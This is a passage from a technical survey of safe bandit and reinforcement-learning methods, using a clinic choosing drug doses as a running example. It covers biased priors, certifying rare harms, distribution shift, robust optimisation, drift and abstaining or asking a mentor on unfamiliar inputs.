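The effect of old data depends mostly on whether they rank the actions correctly. In simulations in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026), the best action had a mean reward of 0.60 and the other 0.50. The learner had 500 earlier observations of each and assumed that the old means were off by at most 0.05. When the old mean of the best action was 0.49, this assumption was wrong, but it still allowed for a mean as high as 0.54. The learner found the best action and had lower regret than a learner without the data. When the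 old mean was 0.40, the learner chose the wrong action in almost every round. The damage was smaller when the old data came from another learning algorithm, because that algorithm had rarely tried the action that looked bad.

The designer can limit the damage by giving old data less weight. If a prior worth $n_0$ patients puts the new dose at 0.40 and the truth is 0.60, the combined estimate passes 0.50 after $n_0$ trials, provided the learner keeps trying the dose. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which chooses a language model to answer each query, uses a prior worth about 1,164 observations. Its analysis of wrong priors finds that tens of observations are enough to override a light prior, but that a light prior also helps less when it is right.

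If the clinic knows a limit $B$ on the bias, it can protect itself better by widening the interval from the old data by $B$. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) cites a result that biased data can then still improve on learning from scratch. But old data used this way can never show which of two options is better when they differ by less than $B$. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) refines the idea by accounting for the directions in feature space in which the data are biased. If the bias is unknown, the choice of exploration rule matters. In simulations in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that started from biased data, a rule that weighs expected regret against information gained beat greedy choice, Thompson sampling and UCB, but UCB did best when the log was larger and more accurate.

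Language models can supply a prior when there is no logged data. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a language model predicts rewards, and the learner treats the predictions as extra observations, weighted by how well calibrated the model has been. This helped when the model had relevant knowledge but hurt when the features were opaque codes. One badly framed prompt raised regret above the plain bandit's even though the model had relevant knowledge.

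A prior can also look accurate on average but be wrong for a particular group. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of 5-FU, a chemotherapy drug that patients with a DPD enzyme deficiency clear too slowly. A prior fitted to the whole population without accounting for DPD status is wrong for these patients. The paper warns that priors from language models may fail on part of the population while appearing more informative than a model of how the body processes the drug.

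### Sharing a representation across tasks

Clinics with similar problems can pool what they learn without assuming their patients are the same. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, each task has its own reward parameters, but all are combinations of the same $r$ underlying vectors. A hundred clinics with 100 features each would need on the order of 10,000 observations to learn separately. With $r=2$ and little noise, the shared method needs on the order of 400 in its first phase and 200 in each later one.

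The method must also meet its limit on reward in every round. Like the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, it begins with slightly altered baseline actions, but it then takes whichever action has the highest estimated reward, without restricting the choice to actions certified as safe. The safety proof relies on the estimates being accurate enough, which depends on the shared structure, normally distributed features and enough data. The paper acknowledges that the assumption about features is restrictive once the learner is choosing the actions. In experiments the method always met the constraint, but the noise in the synthetic data had a variance of one millionth, compared with 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome with even odds.

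Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, extend this approach to full reinforcement learning. Their learner first trains on simulated tasks, where violations harm nobody. On the real task, it starts with a set of candidate policies and one policy that was safe on all the simulated tasks, and mixes them so that every policy it runs is safe. The number of real interactions it needs depends on how varied the tasks are rather than on the number of states and actions, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. These results assume that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones and that a single policy is safe by a margin on every task.

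### The cost of certifying rare harm

Suppose the new dose might also cause liver failure, and the clinic wants to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.1 percent. If $n$ patients take the dose and none has liver failure, the upper bound on the risk $p$ solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

This is the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as the regulatory method for events that a trial did not observe. After 300 patients without an event, the bound is about 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the clinic would need about 4,600 patients for the same bound.

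A dose that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true risk is 0.05 percent, half the limit, the chance of seeing no event in 3,000 patients is only 22 percent. Once events occur, the number of patients needed depends on how close the true rate is to the limit. For a true rate of 5 percent, *How many to sample?* calculates that 1,564 cases are needed for an expected upper bound of 6 percent, and 5,711 for an expected upper bound of 5.5 percent.

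The reliability of the count depends on the follow-up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long. If the clinic detects half of all liver failures, 3,000 patients without a recorded event support a bound of 0.2 percent. The rule also applies to each group separately. If a tenth of the 3,000 have liver disease, the bound for them is 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 30,000 patients in total.

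Better exploration cannot reduce this number, because an algorithm can choose when to give the dose and to whom, but it cannot make an event-free patient more informative. A dose that never causes liver failure and one that causes it in exactly 0.1 percent of patients produce identical data until the first failure. Any rule that certifies the harmless dose after $n$ patients therefore also certifies the harmful one if none of those patients has liver failure. The chance of that is $0.999^n$, which stays above 5 percent until $n$ reaches about 3,000. If the risk is right at the limit, testing that many patients also causes about three liver failures on average.

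### Structure as part of the certificate

Only an assumption that relates the risk in one case to the risk in another can reduce the number of interactions needed. A mild one is that risk never falls as the dose rises. Then, if 3,000 patients take a high dose without an event, that result also certifies every lower dose. Even this assumption fails for warfarin, because too low a dose can cause a stroke.

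Stronger assumptions reduce the number of patients needed even further. Suppose liver failure occurs when the clinic's blood marker exceeds 0.10, and 300 patients on the new dose have normally distributed readings with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so the risk under the fitted normal distribution is about 3 in 10 million. The clinic would appear to have certified that the risk is below 0.1 percent with a tenth of the patients otherwise needed.

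Suppose 1 patient in 200 lacks an enzyme and has a reading of 0.50. The true risk is then 0.5 percent, five times the limit. There is a 22 percent chance that none of the 300 patients has the deficiency, in which case nothing in the data contradicts the normal curve. The rule of three, applied to the same patients, gives a bound of 1 percent, which is correct but too high for the dose to be approved.

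The same thing happens when a language model supplies observations. If the clinic added 2,700 predicted outcomes without liver failure to 300 real ones, it would pass the test for a liver failure rate below 0.1 percent, even though the real outcomes only support a rate below 1 percent.

The clinic can still use strong assumptions to decide which dose is worth trying, because a wrong guess about recovery means fewer patients recover, and further trials can correct it. For the certificate, the clinic can make fewer assumptions and rely on data such as counts of events within recorded groups, but it then needs the full 3,000 patients.

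## Keeping guarantees when the data distribution changes

The certificates described so far depend on errors in past outcomes averaging out, so that the confidence set contains the true model, and on that model giving the next patient's expected cost. If the limit applies to an average, they also depend on future patients resembling past ones. A change in the data can violate any of these assumptions, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

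| What goes wrong | Example at the clinic | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of contexts changes | More patients have liver disease | The average over past patients no longer predicts the average over future ones |
| The link from action to outcome changes | A new supplier's pills are stronger | The confidence set describes the old effect of the dose and may exclude the current one |
| Some recorded outcomes are false | A clerk misses some adverse events | Errors in the outcomes no longer average out to zero |
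| The model class was wrong from the start | The model has no term for liver disease | No model in the class is true, so the confidence set cannot contain the true one |

Researchers call the first case covariate shift and the second concept drift. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of concept drift. Young, educated customers in the United States store their files in the cloud, but similar customers in some emerging markets may prefer flash drives. The clinic can see a change in its mix of patients from their records before it treats them, but it can see concept drift only in the outcomes.

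### When the mix of patients changes

In the earlier example, the new dose causes adverse events in 2 percent of most patients and in 50 percent of the tenth with liver disease, for an average of 0.068. If the share with liver disease rises to 30 percent, the average becomes

$$0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.50=0.164,$$

well above the limit of 0.10. The dose breaks the limit once the share passes one sixth, although its effect on each kind of patient is the same as before.

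A limit that holds in every context still holds after this change. If the clinic gives the new dose only to patients without liver disease, the average event rate rises only from 0.022 to 0.026. But the clinic has to rely on estimates, which are poor for contexts where it has little data. Among 100 patients on the new dose, only about 10 would have liver disease. If their true event rate were 0.20, there would be a 38 percent chance of seeing at most one event among them, which would give a fitted rate of 0.10 or less. Giving this group the new dose by mistake would cause 16 extra events per 1,000 patients under the old mix and 48 under the new one.

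When the clinic knows the new patient mix, it can correct its averages by reweighting old records. Each patient with liver disease counts $0.30/0.10=3$ times, and every other patient counts $0.70/0.90\approx0.78$ times. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 old records give about as much precision as 690 records from the new mix.

If the clinic must choose a policy before it sees the new patients, it can assume a bounded density ratio, meaning that no kind of patient becomes more than $B$ times as common. The worst average cost is then the average among the fraction $1/B$ of patients with the highest expected cost. This is the CVaR formula again, with $\beta=1-1/B$, applied to expected costs. For $B=3$ it gives exactly 0.164. The assumption fails if the new patients include a kind missing from the log, because the ratio is then infinite. For such patients the clinic needs other evidence,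 or a rule for declining to decide.

### The worst case over a Kullback–Leibler ball

Distributionally robust learning also prepares for changes in the outcomes. It chooses the policy that performs best under the least favourable distribution in a set around the logged one. Blanchet and colleagues define this set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\log\frac{dP}{dP_0}\Big],$$

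which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $P$ gives more weight to cases that are rare under $P_0$. A KL ball of radius $\delta$ contains every $P$ with $D(P\|P_0)\le\delta$.

Nobody can search through all these distributions one by one, but a dual formula reduces the problem to a search over a single number $\alpha$:

$$\inf_{D(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]=\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

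Here $Y(\pi(X))$ is the reward under policy $\pi$. For a cost $C$, the worst case is the highest value, and the formula becomes

$$\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big]+\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

The rise in liver disease from 10 to 30 percent has a KL divergence of $0.3\ln3+0.7\ln(0.7/0.9)\approx0.154$. With this divergence as the radius and an event rate of 0.068, the minimum is at $\alpha\approx0.67$ and the worst-case event rate is 0.244. In that worst case, each patient who had an event has weight 3.6 and every other patient has weight 0.81. The worst-case rate is higher than the actual rate after the change, 0.164, because the KL ball also contains distributions in which the dose itself becomes more dangerous.

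Blanchet and colleagues estimate the worst case from a log by replacing the expectation with a propensity-weighted average and solving for $\alpha$ numerically. They prove that the policy with the best estimated worst case falls short of the best robust value by order $1/\sqrt n$, and that no method can improve on this order. Finding that policy is hard in general, so in practice they alternate between improving the policy and improving $\alpha$, a procedure that may stop at a local optimum.

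When outcomes are yes-or-no, the worst case depends only on a policy's average rate, so the policy with the best average also has the best worst case. With a radius of 0.02, the new dose's worst-case recovery rate is about 0.50, down from an average of 0.60, and the standard dose's is about 0.40, down from 0.50, so their order stays the same. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) repeat a similar warning from earlier work that the robust objective can reduce to the ordinary one when the loss is binary. The clinic could use the KL ball to test a dose against a fixed limit, but not to choose between doses by recovery rate.

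### Choosing the radius

Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the radius. The designer can measure how much past environments differed from one another, or treat robustness as insurance by setting the largest acceptable loss in guaranteed value and choosing the largest radius that stays within it.

They tested both on data from an experiment with 180,002 voters in 101 Michigan cities, in which researchers had sent each voter either nothing or one of four letters encouraging them to vote. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the action. When they repeatedly split the cities into two groups, about 90 percent of the estimated divergences between the groups were below 0.2. They then trained policies on all cities but one and tested them on the city left out. At the 5th percentile of cities, the ordinary policy had a reward of −0.110, compared with −0.079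 for the robust policy with radius 0.2 and −0.068 with radius 0.3. Average rewards were similar. Increasing the radius to 0.4 did not improve the reward at that percentile any further, and the policy shown for that radius sent most voters nothing.

A robust safety guarantee needs an action that is safe both before and after the distribution changes. A radius of 0.2 would therefore be useless for the clinic. The standard dose has an event rate of 0.04, but its worst-case rate at that radius is 0.21, which is above the limit of 0.10. The worst case already reaches the limit at a radius of 0.034, so any larger radius would leave the clinic with no permitted treatment.

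### Sets that are too small or too large

A common criticism is that worst-case sets are either too small to protect anyone or too large to be useful. Shen and colleagues' test on a large stroke trial shows both problems. They removed half of the patients who were not fully conscious from the training data, so the test patients were sicker. Under random treatment, the average cost was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. The KL method gave upper bounds of 0.30 at radius 0.01 and 0.374 at radius 0.1, both below the true test cost. At radius 1 the bound was 0.74, almost twice the true cost. A radius slightly above 0.1 would have worked well, but a designer could not have known this without the test data.

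Some radii are small because they cover only sampling error. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a lower confidence bound that is also a worst case over a KL set. The part of the radius that allows for chance shrinks as data accumulate, and is about 0.002 for 1,000 patients at 95 percent confidence. The clinic's change in liver disease has a divergence of about 0.12, measured in the same direction. Such a bound therefore protects well against an unlucky sample but hardly at all against a new population.

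Designers can make the worst case less conservative by excluding changes they can rule out or measure. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is the sum of a part for contexts and a part for outcomes given contexts. A joint ball allows either part to use the whole radius. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should correct for observed changes in contexts directly and keep the worst case for outcomes. Their method puts a separate ball around the outcome distribution in each context. With a radius of 0.02 and the old mix of patients, the clinic's worst-case event rates are 0.054 for patients without liver disease and 0.60 for those with it. The average is 0.108, compared with 0.124 under the joint ball.

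In simulations with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, Wang and colleagues' policy had a robust value of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for a method designed for joint shifts. Their method maximizes this robust value. When they perturbed the reward distributions at random, the lowest rewards were much closer, at 0.217 for their policy and 0.202 for the other method.

Shen and colleagues' reply is to change how the set measures distance. KL divergence is infinite if the new population includes a 60-year-old and the log contains nobody of exactly that age, even if it has many patients aged 59. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With squared distance as the price of moving, the worst-case cost over a set of radius $\epsilon$ is

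$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\epsilon\lambda+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{\zeta}\big(f(\zeta)-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $f(\zeta)$ is the expected cost in context $\zeta$. Each patient can move to a more costly context, but $\lambda$ charges for the distance.

The designer still has to choose the distance scale. If patients with and without liver disease are 1 unit apart, a radius of 0.2 lets the share with liver disease rise from 10 to 30 percent, and the worst-case event rate is 0.164. If they are 2 units apart, the same radius lets the share rise only to 15 percent, the worst-case rate is 0.092, and the dose passes. The formula also needs a cost for contexts that the log may not contain. In the stroke trial, Shen and colleagues set the smallest radius by comparing two halves of the training data. The resulting bounds, 0.53 and 0.59 depending on the computation, were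 valid but exceeded the true cost of 0.38 by 39 and 55 percent.

### Using knowledge of causes

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, criticize sets based only on distance because they can include impossible cases, such as negative ages, or implausibly large changes in outcomes. They describe the data with structural equations, in which each variable is a linear combination of its direct causes, plus an intercept and noise. Statistical tests show which equations differ between data sets. The designer fits those equations separately to several subsets of the data to get a range for each coefficient. An optimizer then finds the worst case within these ranges.

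Suppose records from several hospitals show that between 10 and 30 percent of patients have liver disease, and that the disease adds between 0.40 and 0.55 to the risk of the new dose. If the risk for other patients stays at 0.02, the worst-case overall risk is $0.02+0.30\times0.55=0.185$. The worst-case risk over a joint KL ball just large enough to include this case is 0.246.

Avery and colleagues' causal method estimated worst-case rewards more accurately than KL methods on simulated data and the Michigan voting data, but it didn't learn better policies from the voting data. It was more useful on simulated data, where the KL methods sometimes failed to converge. In the voting test, the "true" worst case was the worst city in the data set, so the test gives little evidence about changes larger than those between Michigan cities. The method also requires knowing the direct causes of every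 uncertain variable, and it did less well when the true relationships were far from linear. It replaces the choice of one radius with many smaller assumptions, which a doctor may find easier to check.

### Effects that drift over time

A learner that keeps collecting data can follow a gradual change by relying more on recent outcomes, for example with a sliding window that uses only the last $w$ patients. Suppose the event rate of the new dose rises steadily from 0.06 to 0.10 over 1,000 patients on that dose. At the end, the average over all 1,000 is 0.02 too low, with a standard error of 0.009. The average over the last 250 is only 0.005 too low, but its standard error is 0.019. The sum of the underestimate and the standard error is smallest with a window of about 400.

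The window also limits what the learner can certify. With the confidence interval from the clinic's first example, certifying a dose with an observed event rate of 0.06 takes about 5,300 patients, so a learner that keeps only the last 400 could never certify it. Discounting has a similar effect, but it reduces the weight of old outcomes gradually. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outcome that is 100 patients old counts 37 percent as much as the newest one.

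A restart discards all earlier data, which helps after a sudden change, but the learner must then collect enough new data to show that exploring is safe. With the randomized rule for a limit at every round, the clinic needed about 770 patients to collect its first 100 outcomes on the new dose. If it restarted every 770 patients, it would never get past this slow phase.

Change detection avoids needless restarts by waiting for evidence, but patients remain exposed to any increased risk during the delay. If the clinic knows that the old event rate was 0.06, a single test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 120 patients on the dose for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.12. About 15 of them would have adverse events, compared with 7 at the old rate. Repeated testing requires a stricter threshold, so detection takes longer.

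No method can guarantee that a safety limit holds in every round if the distribution changes suddenly and without warning. Until the first outcomes after the change arrive, the data look the same as if nothing had changed, so a learner that would have given the new dose without the change still gives it. A guarantee therefore needs either advance warning or a known limit on how fast the event rate can rise. If the rate can rise by at most $v$ per patient, the clinic can add $v$ times each observation's age, counted in patients, to that observation before computing the upper bound.

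Some work on full reinforcement learning tries to get the warning from forecasts. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new constraints from predicted contexts, because a shift can invalidate what the learner knows about which actions are safe. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the predicted change by a cautious estimate of the largest change from which the learner can recover in time. If this ratio $\rho$ exceeds 1, the cost limit falls to

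$$\tau-\lambda(\rho-1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method reacts. With $\rho=1.5$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the clinic's limit would fall from 0.10 to 0.075. In a driving simulator with changing traffic, the method mainly reduced violations shortly after each change. Its protection depends on the forecast. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) makes its own safety claims conditional on accurate detection and prediction, correct constraints, and an available safe action or fallback.

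### False outcomes and wrong models

If up to $C$ of $n$ recorded outcomes may be false, the observed event rate can be off by up to $C/n$. With 300 patients on the new dose and up to 10 missed events, an observed rate of 0.06 could mean a true rate of 0.093, before allowing for chance. A learner that knows $C$ can add $C/n$ to its safety margin. This addition shrinks as data accumulate if $C$ is fixed, but if a clerk misses a tenth of all events, $C$ grows with the data. In a linear model, a false record does the most damage where there is little other data, so a robust learner can give records there less weight.

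A model that is approximately right needs a similar margin. If the best model in the class is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner can certify against $\tau-\varepsilon$ instead of $\tau$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the clinic's working limit would be 0.07, which halves its safety gap. This works only for small errors. For example, a model with no term for liver disease predicts 0.068 for patients whose true rate is 0.50, and that error of 0.43 is too large for any usable margin to cover.

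A change in contexts also does more harm when the model is wrong. Predicting 0.068 for everyone is correct on average under the old mix of contexts, but 0.096 too low under the new one. Blanchet and colleagues make a similar point about policies. If the designer allows only simple policies, the best of them can change with the population, even if the log covers every group well.

Qin and Zhang's OE2D framework for large action sets has a regret theorem that extends to misspecified models, corrupted rewards and shifts in the context distribution, but the theorem includes no cost limit.

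### A linear bandit with drift and a safety constraint

Das, Radji and colleagues (2026) present Dri-MED in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*. The algorithm chooses an action for each member of a fixed group of users in each episode. The distribution of contexts can change between episodes, but every action's expected reward must be at least $1-\epsilon$ times that of a baseline policy.

The algorithm first divides each observation by its noise level, so that noisy outcomes count less, and fits a linear model that gives older episodes less weight. It then sets the safety threshold using an optimistic estimate of the baseline's reward, which makes the threshold stricter. Finally, it draws an action at random. An action's probability is lower the further its estimated reward is below the highest estimate, and lower still if its lowest plausible reward is below the threshold. This second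 penalty grows when the algorithm estimates that it has been breaking the constraint. Actions with little data get extra probability.

With $d$ features, the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. If the noisiest observations have four times the variance of the least noisy, the bound is twice what it would be with equal variances. The expected number of violations is of order $d$, again up to logarithms. This is few over a long run, but most of them would affect the early patients.

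The main limitation, which Das and colleagues state openly, is the assumption that each action has the same average result in every context and that drift changes only the noise. The theorem therefore does not cover a rise in liver disease that makes the new dose more dangerous on average. It also does not cover any drift in a single yes-or-no outcome, because the variance of such an outcome depends only on its average, so the noise cannot change while the average stays fixed. The assumption could fit the clinic's blood marker if a new laboratory machine gave noisier readings with the same average.

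In simulations with 10 users, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes, Dri-MED's regret was at most about a tenth of the best competing algorithm's, and its violation rate fell to zero after an initial phase. The competitors ignored drift, individual preferences and the safety constraint. The test therefore shows that using this information helps, but not that Dri-MED beats other safe algorithms.

### Which theorems combine safety, low regret and robustness

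Some safety guarantees hold under certain kinds of distribution change. LC-LUCB, the linear algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, limits the expected cost of each action under any change in the mix of patient contexts, as long as the linear model is correct and each dose keeps the same effect. Sarkar and Sinha also allow arbitrary contexts, but they limit only the total constraint violation.

| Result | Safety | Low regret | Change covered |
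|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB | Expected cost at every round | Yes | Mix of contexts |
| Sarkar and Sinha | Total violation | Yes | Mix of contexts |
| Das and colleagues | Few expected violations | Yes | Contexts that affect only the noise |
| Hu and colleagues, CS-UCCB | Expected cost at every round | Yes | None in the regret bound |
| Qin and Zhang | None | Yes | Mix of contexts, false rewards, wrong models |
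| Blanchet and colleagues | None | Yes, for a policy learned from a log | Contexts and outcomes within a KL ball |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Yes, for a policy learned from a log | Outcomes within a KL ball in each context |
| Tomashevskiy | Tighter limits before predicted changes | No | Changes that the forecast detects |

None of these theorems combines a cost limit at every round with low regret when the effect of an action changes. If the change is sudden and comes without warning, no such theorem is possible unless the learner stays with actions that remain safe afterward. A guarantee may still be possible for slow drift with a known maximum speed. The learner would have to widen its cost bounds as its data aged, and its safe action would have to start far enough below the cost limit to remain safe despite the drift.

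## Abstaining or asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting old records cannot help with a patient who resembles nobody in them. For such a patient, the learner can abstain and leave the case to a default treatment, or it can ask a doctor what to do. Both options are most valuable when one wrong decision can do harm that later successes cannot make up for.

### Why bounded rewards hide catastrophe

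Most bandit theory assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. One mistake then loses at most 1 unit of reward, and a regret of $\sqrt T$ allows 1,000 such mistakes in a million rounds. An algorithm can therefore try every action without losing too much reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this way of learning is unacceptable for a surgical robot.

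Suppose the clinic considers a fatal reaction as bad as 1,000 lost recoveries. If the new dose gains 0.10 recoveries per patient, one death cancels the gain from 10,000 patients. But if the clinic records the death as a reward of 0, like any other failure to recover, it counts as a loss of only 0.50 compared with the standard dose, which the gain from five patients offsets. The conservative algorithms that save credit before they explore also depend on a known worst case, because no amount of credit could cover a loss of unlimited size.

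Some bandit models let the learner abstain. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024) gives abstention a reward of 0 and keeps all other rewards between −1 and 1. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (2024) gives abstention either a fixed regret or a fixed reward. Neither model covers irreparable errors.

### A choice between committing and abstaining

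Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, allow losses of any size. In each round the learner sees a context $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns an expected reward $r(x)$ of at most 1, with no lower limit. The model places the most familiar case at the origin, where committing is beneficial, and uses the distance $\|x\|$ to measure how unfamiliar a context is. It also assumes that rewards change smoothly:

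$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The reward can therefore fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. When the learner abstains, it gets no information about the reward it would have earned by committing.

The clinic could treat the new dose as committing and the standard dose as abstaining, and measure rewards as gains over the standard dose.

### Two impossibility results

A learner that commits in the first round regardless of the context can have infinite expected regret. Suppose $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$. The expected regret is then at least

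$$L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|-1,$$

which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution has this property. Half of its draws lie within 1 unit of the centre, but about 6 percent lie more than 10 units away and 0.06 percent more than 1,000. Since ten times the distance is about a tenth as likely, each tenfold range of distances adds about the same amount to the average, and the sum has no limit. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not help, because the first commitment then carries the same risk. The result does need such extreme contexts. If every measurement has a limited range, as age does, the expected loss is finite, though it may still be very large.

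No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) if inputs can be arbitrarily far from the familiar case. Suppose $T=1{,}000$ patients are all at distance 1,000 from the familiar case, and $L=1$. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn $1-\|x\|$, which is −999 for these patients. Both reward functions satisfy the smoothness assumption and agree at the origin, so the learner can tell them apart only by committing. Committing once loses 999 in the second case, and never committing loses 1,000 in the first. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is at least about 500 whatever the learner does. The same argument works for any large $T$ with patients at distance $T$, so regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

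In this argument, the distance grows with the number of rounds. If contexts come from one fixed distribution, a larger loss is tolerable over a longer run, and Liaw and Plaut's algorithm uses this fact.

### The trusted region

The algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar case and divides the space into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. The bins that touch the ball form the trusted region, and the learner abstains everywhere else. For each bin $B$ in the region, it keeps the number of commitments $k_B$ and their average reward $\hat\mu_B$. It stops committing in a bin for good once

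$$\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k_B)+L\sqrt n\,w<0 .$$

The noise allowance, $\gamma(k)$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, and the last term accounts for differences between patients in the same bin. When the inequality holds, the learner has certified that the bin is harmful. Until then, it commits for every patient in the bin.

Inside the trusted region, the learner keeps trying until the data show harm, whereas the rule for a cost limit at every round forbids a decision until the data show that it is safe. The learner's approach therefore limits the size of errors but does not prevent them. Under the smoothness assumption, no expected loss in the region can be much larger than $L\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million rounds with $L=1$.

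The learner detects large harms faster than small ones. With a million rounds, one feature, $L=1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, if the observed averages match the true ones, the learner abandons a bin with an average reward of −10 after 2 trials, for a total loss of 20. It abandons a bin with an average of −1 after 115 trials, for a loss of 115, and one with an average of −0.1 after about 13,800 trials, for a loss of about 1,380. The region has about 2,800 bins, and the learner has to discover the harm in each one separately.

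The first patient's risk depends on the length of the run. The expected loss allowed for one patient is about 7 in a run of 1,000 patients and 14 in a run of a million. A clinic would find this hard to justify, since the first patient gains nothing from there being more patients later. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed $T$, because a long enough run makes up for any loss. The model therefore does not fully represent a patient's death.

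### The regret bound and the effect of dimension

Let $q_T$ be the probability that a context lies at distance $\ln T$ or more, and let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise. If contexts come independently from one distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2+L)\;+\;q_T\,T .$$

The first term of the bound balances two losses inside the region. Ignoring logarithms, there are about $w^{-n}$ bins, and the learner loses at most about $1/w$ in each clearly harmful bin before abandoning it, for a total of $w^{-(n+1)}$. The learner may never abandon bins with rewards just below zero, where it can lose about $w$ per round, or $wT$ in total. The two totals are equal when $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. The second term is the benefit the learner misses by abstaining outside the region.

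For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is 10,000 with one feature and about 316,000 with ten. Including the logarithms multiplies the one-feature term by 191, to 1.9 million, whereas a learner that always abstains loses at most 1 million. Even without constants, that term falls below the number of rounds only after about 25 million rounds. More features also create too many bins to learn about. With two features, the region has about 600,000 bins, so a million patients spread evenly would provide fewer than two trials per bin.

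The second term depends on how often unfamiliar patients arrive. In a run of a million contexts drawn from the Cauchy distribution, about 4.6 percent fall outside the region, so the learner could miss a benefit of up to 46,000. Hardly any contexts fall outside it with a normal distribution of variance 5.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one feature, these two distributions and up to 500,000 rounds. Their algorithm did well whether committing always earned 1 or earned $1-|x|$. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three of the four combinations of distribution and reward, but failed badly when the Cauchy distribution produced extreme contexts and committing on them was harmful. They included no other risk-sensitive algorithm because they found none that allowed a fair comparison. The simulations satisfied the smoothness assumption exactly, so they do not test what happens when it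 fails.

### Asking a mentor

A learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs forgoes any benefit from acting on them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell on its own which is which. A mentor who knows can show it the right action before it tries either.

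Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the learner a mentor and a stricter objective. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding it throughout is the product of these payoffs, so regret becomes

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. A payoff of 0.999 in every round looks excellent as an average, but over 1,000 rounds the product is only 0.37. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, the risk per round would have to stay below about 0.005 percent. The aim is therefore for total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, whereas ordinary theory asks this only of the average.

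The learner never observes the payoffs, only the actions that the mentor takes when asked. To transfer this advice, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

If the mentor chose an action for one patient, the same action is nearly as safe for a similar patient.

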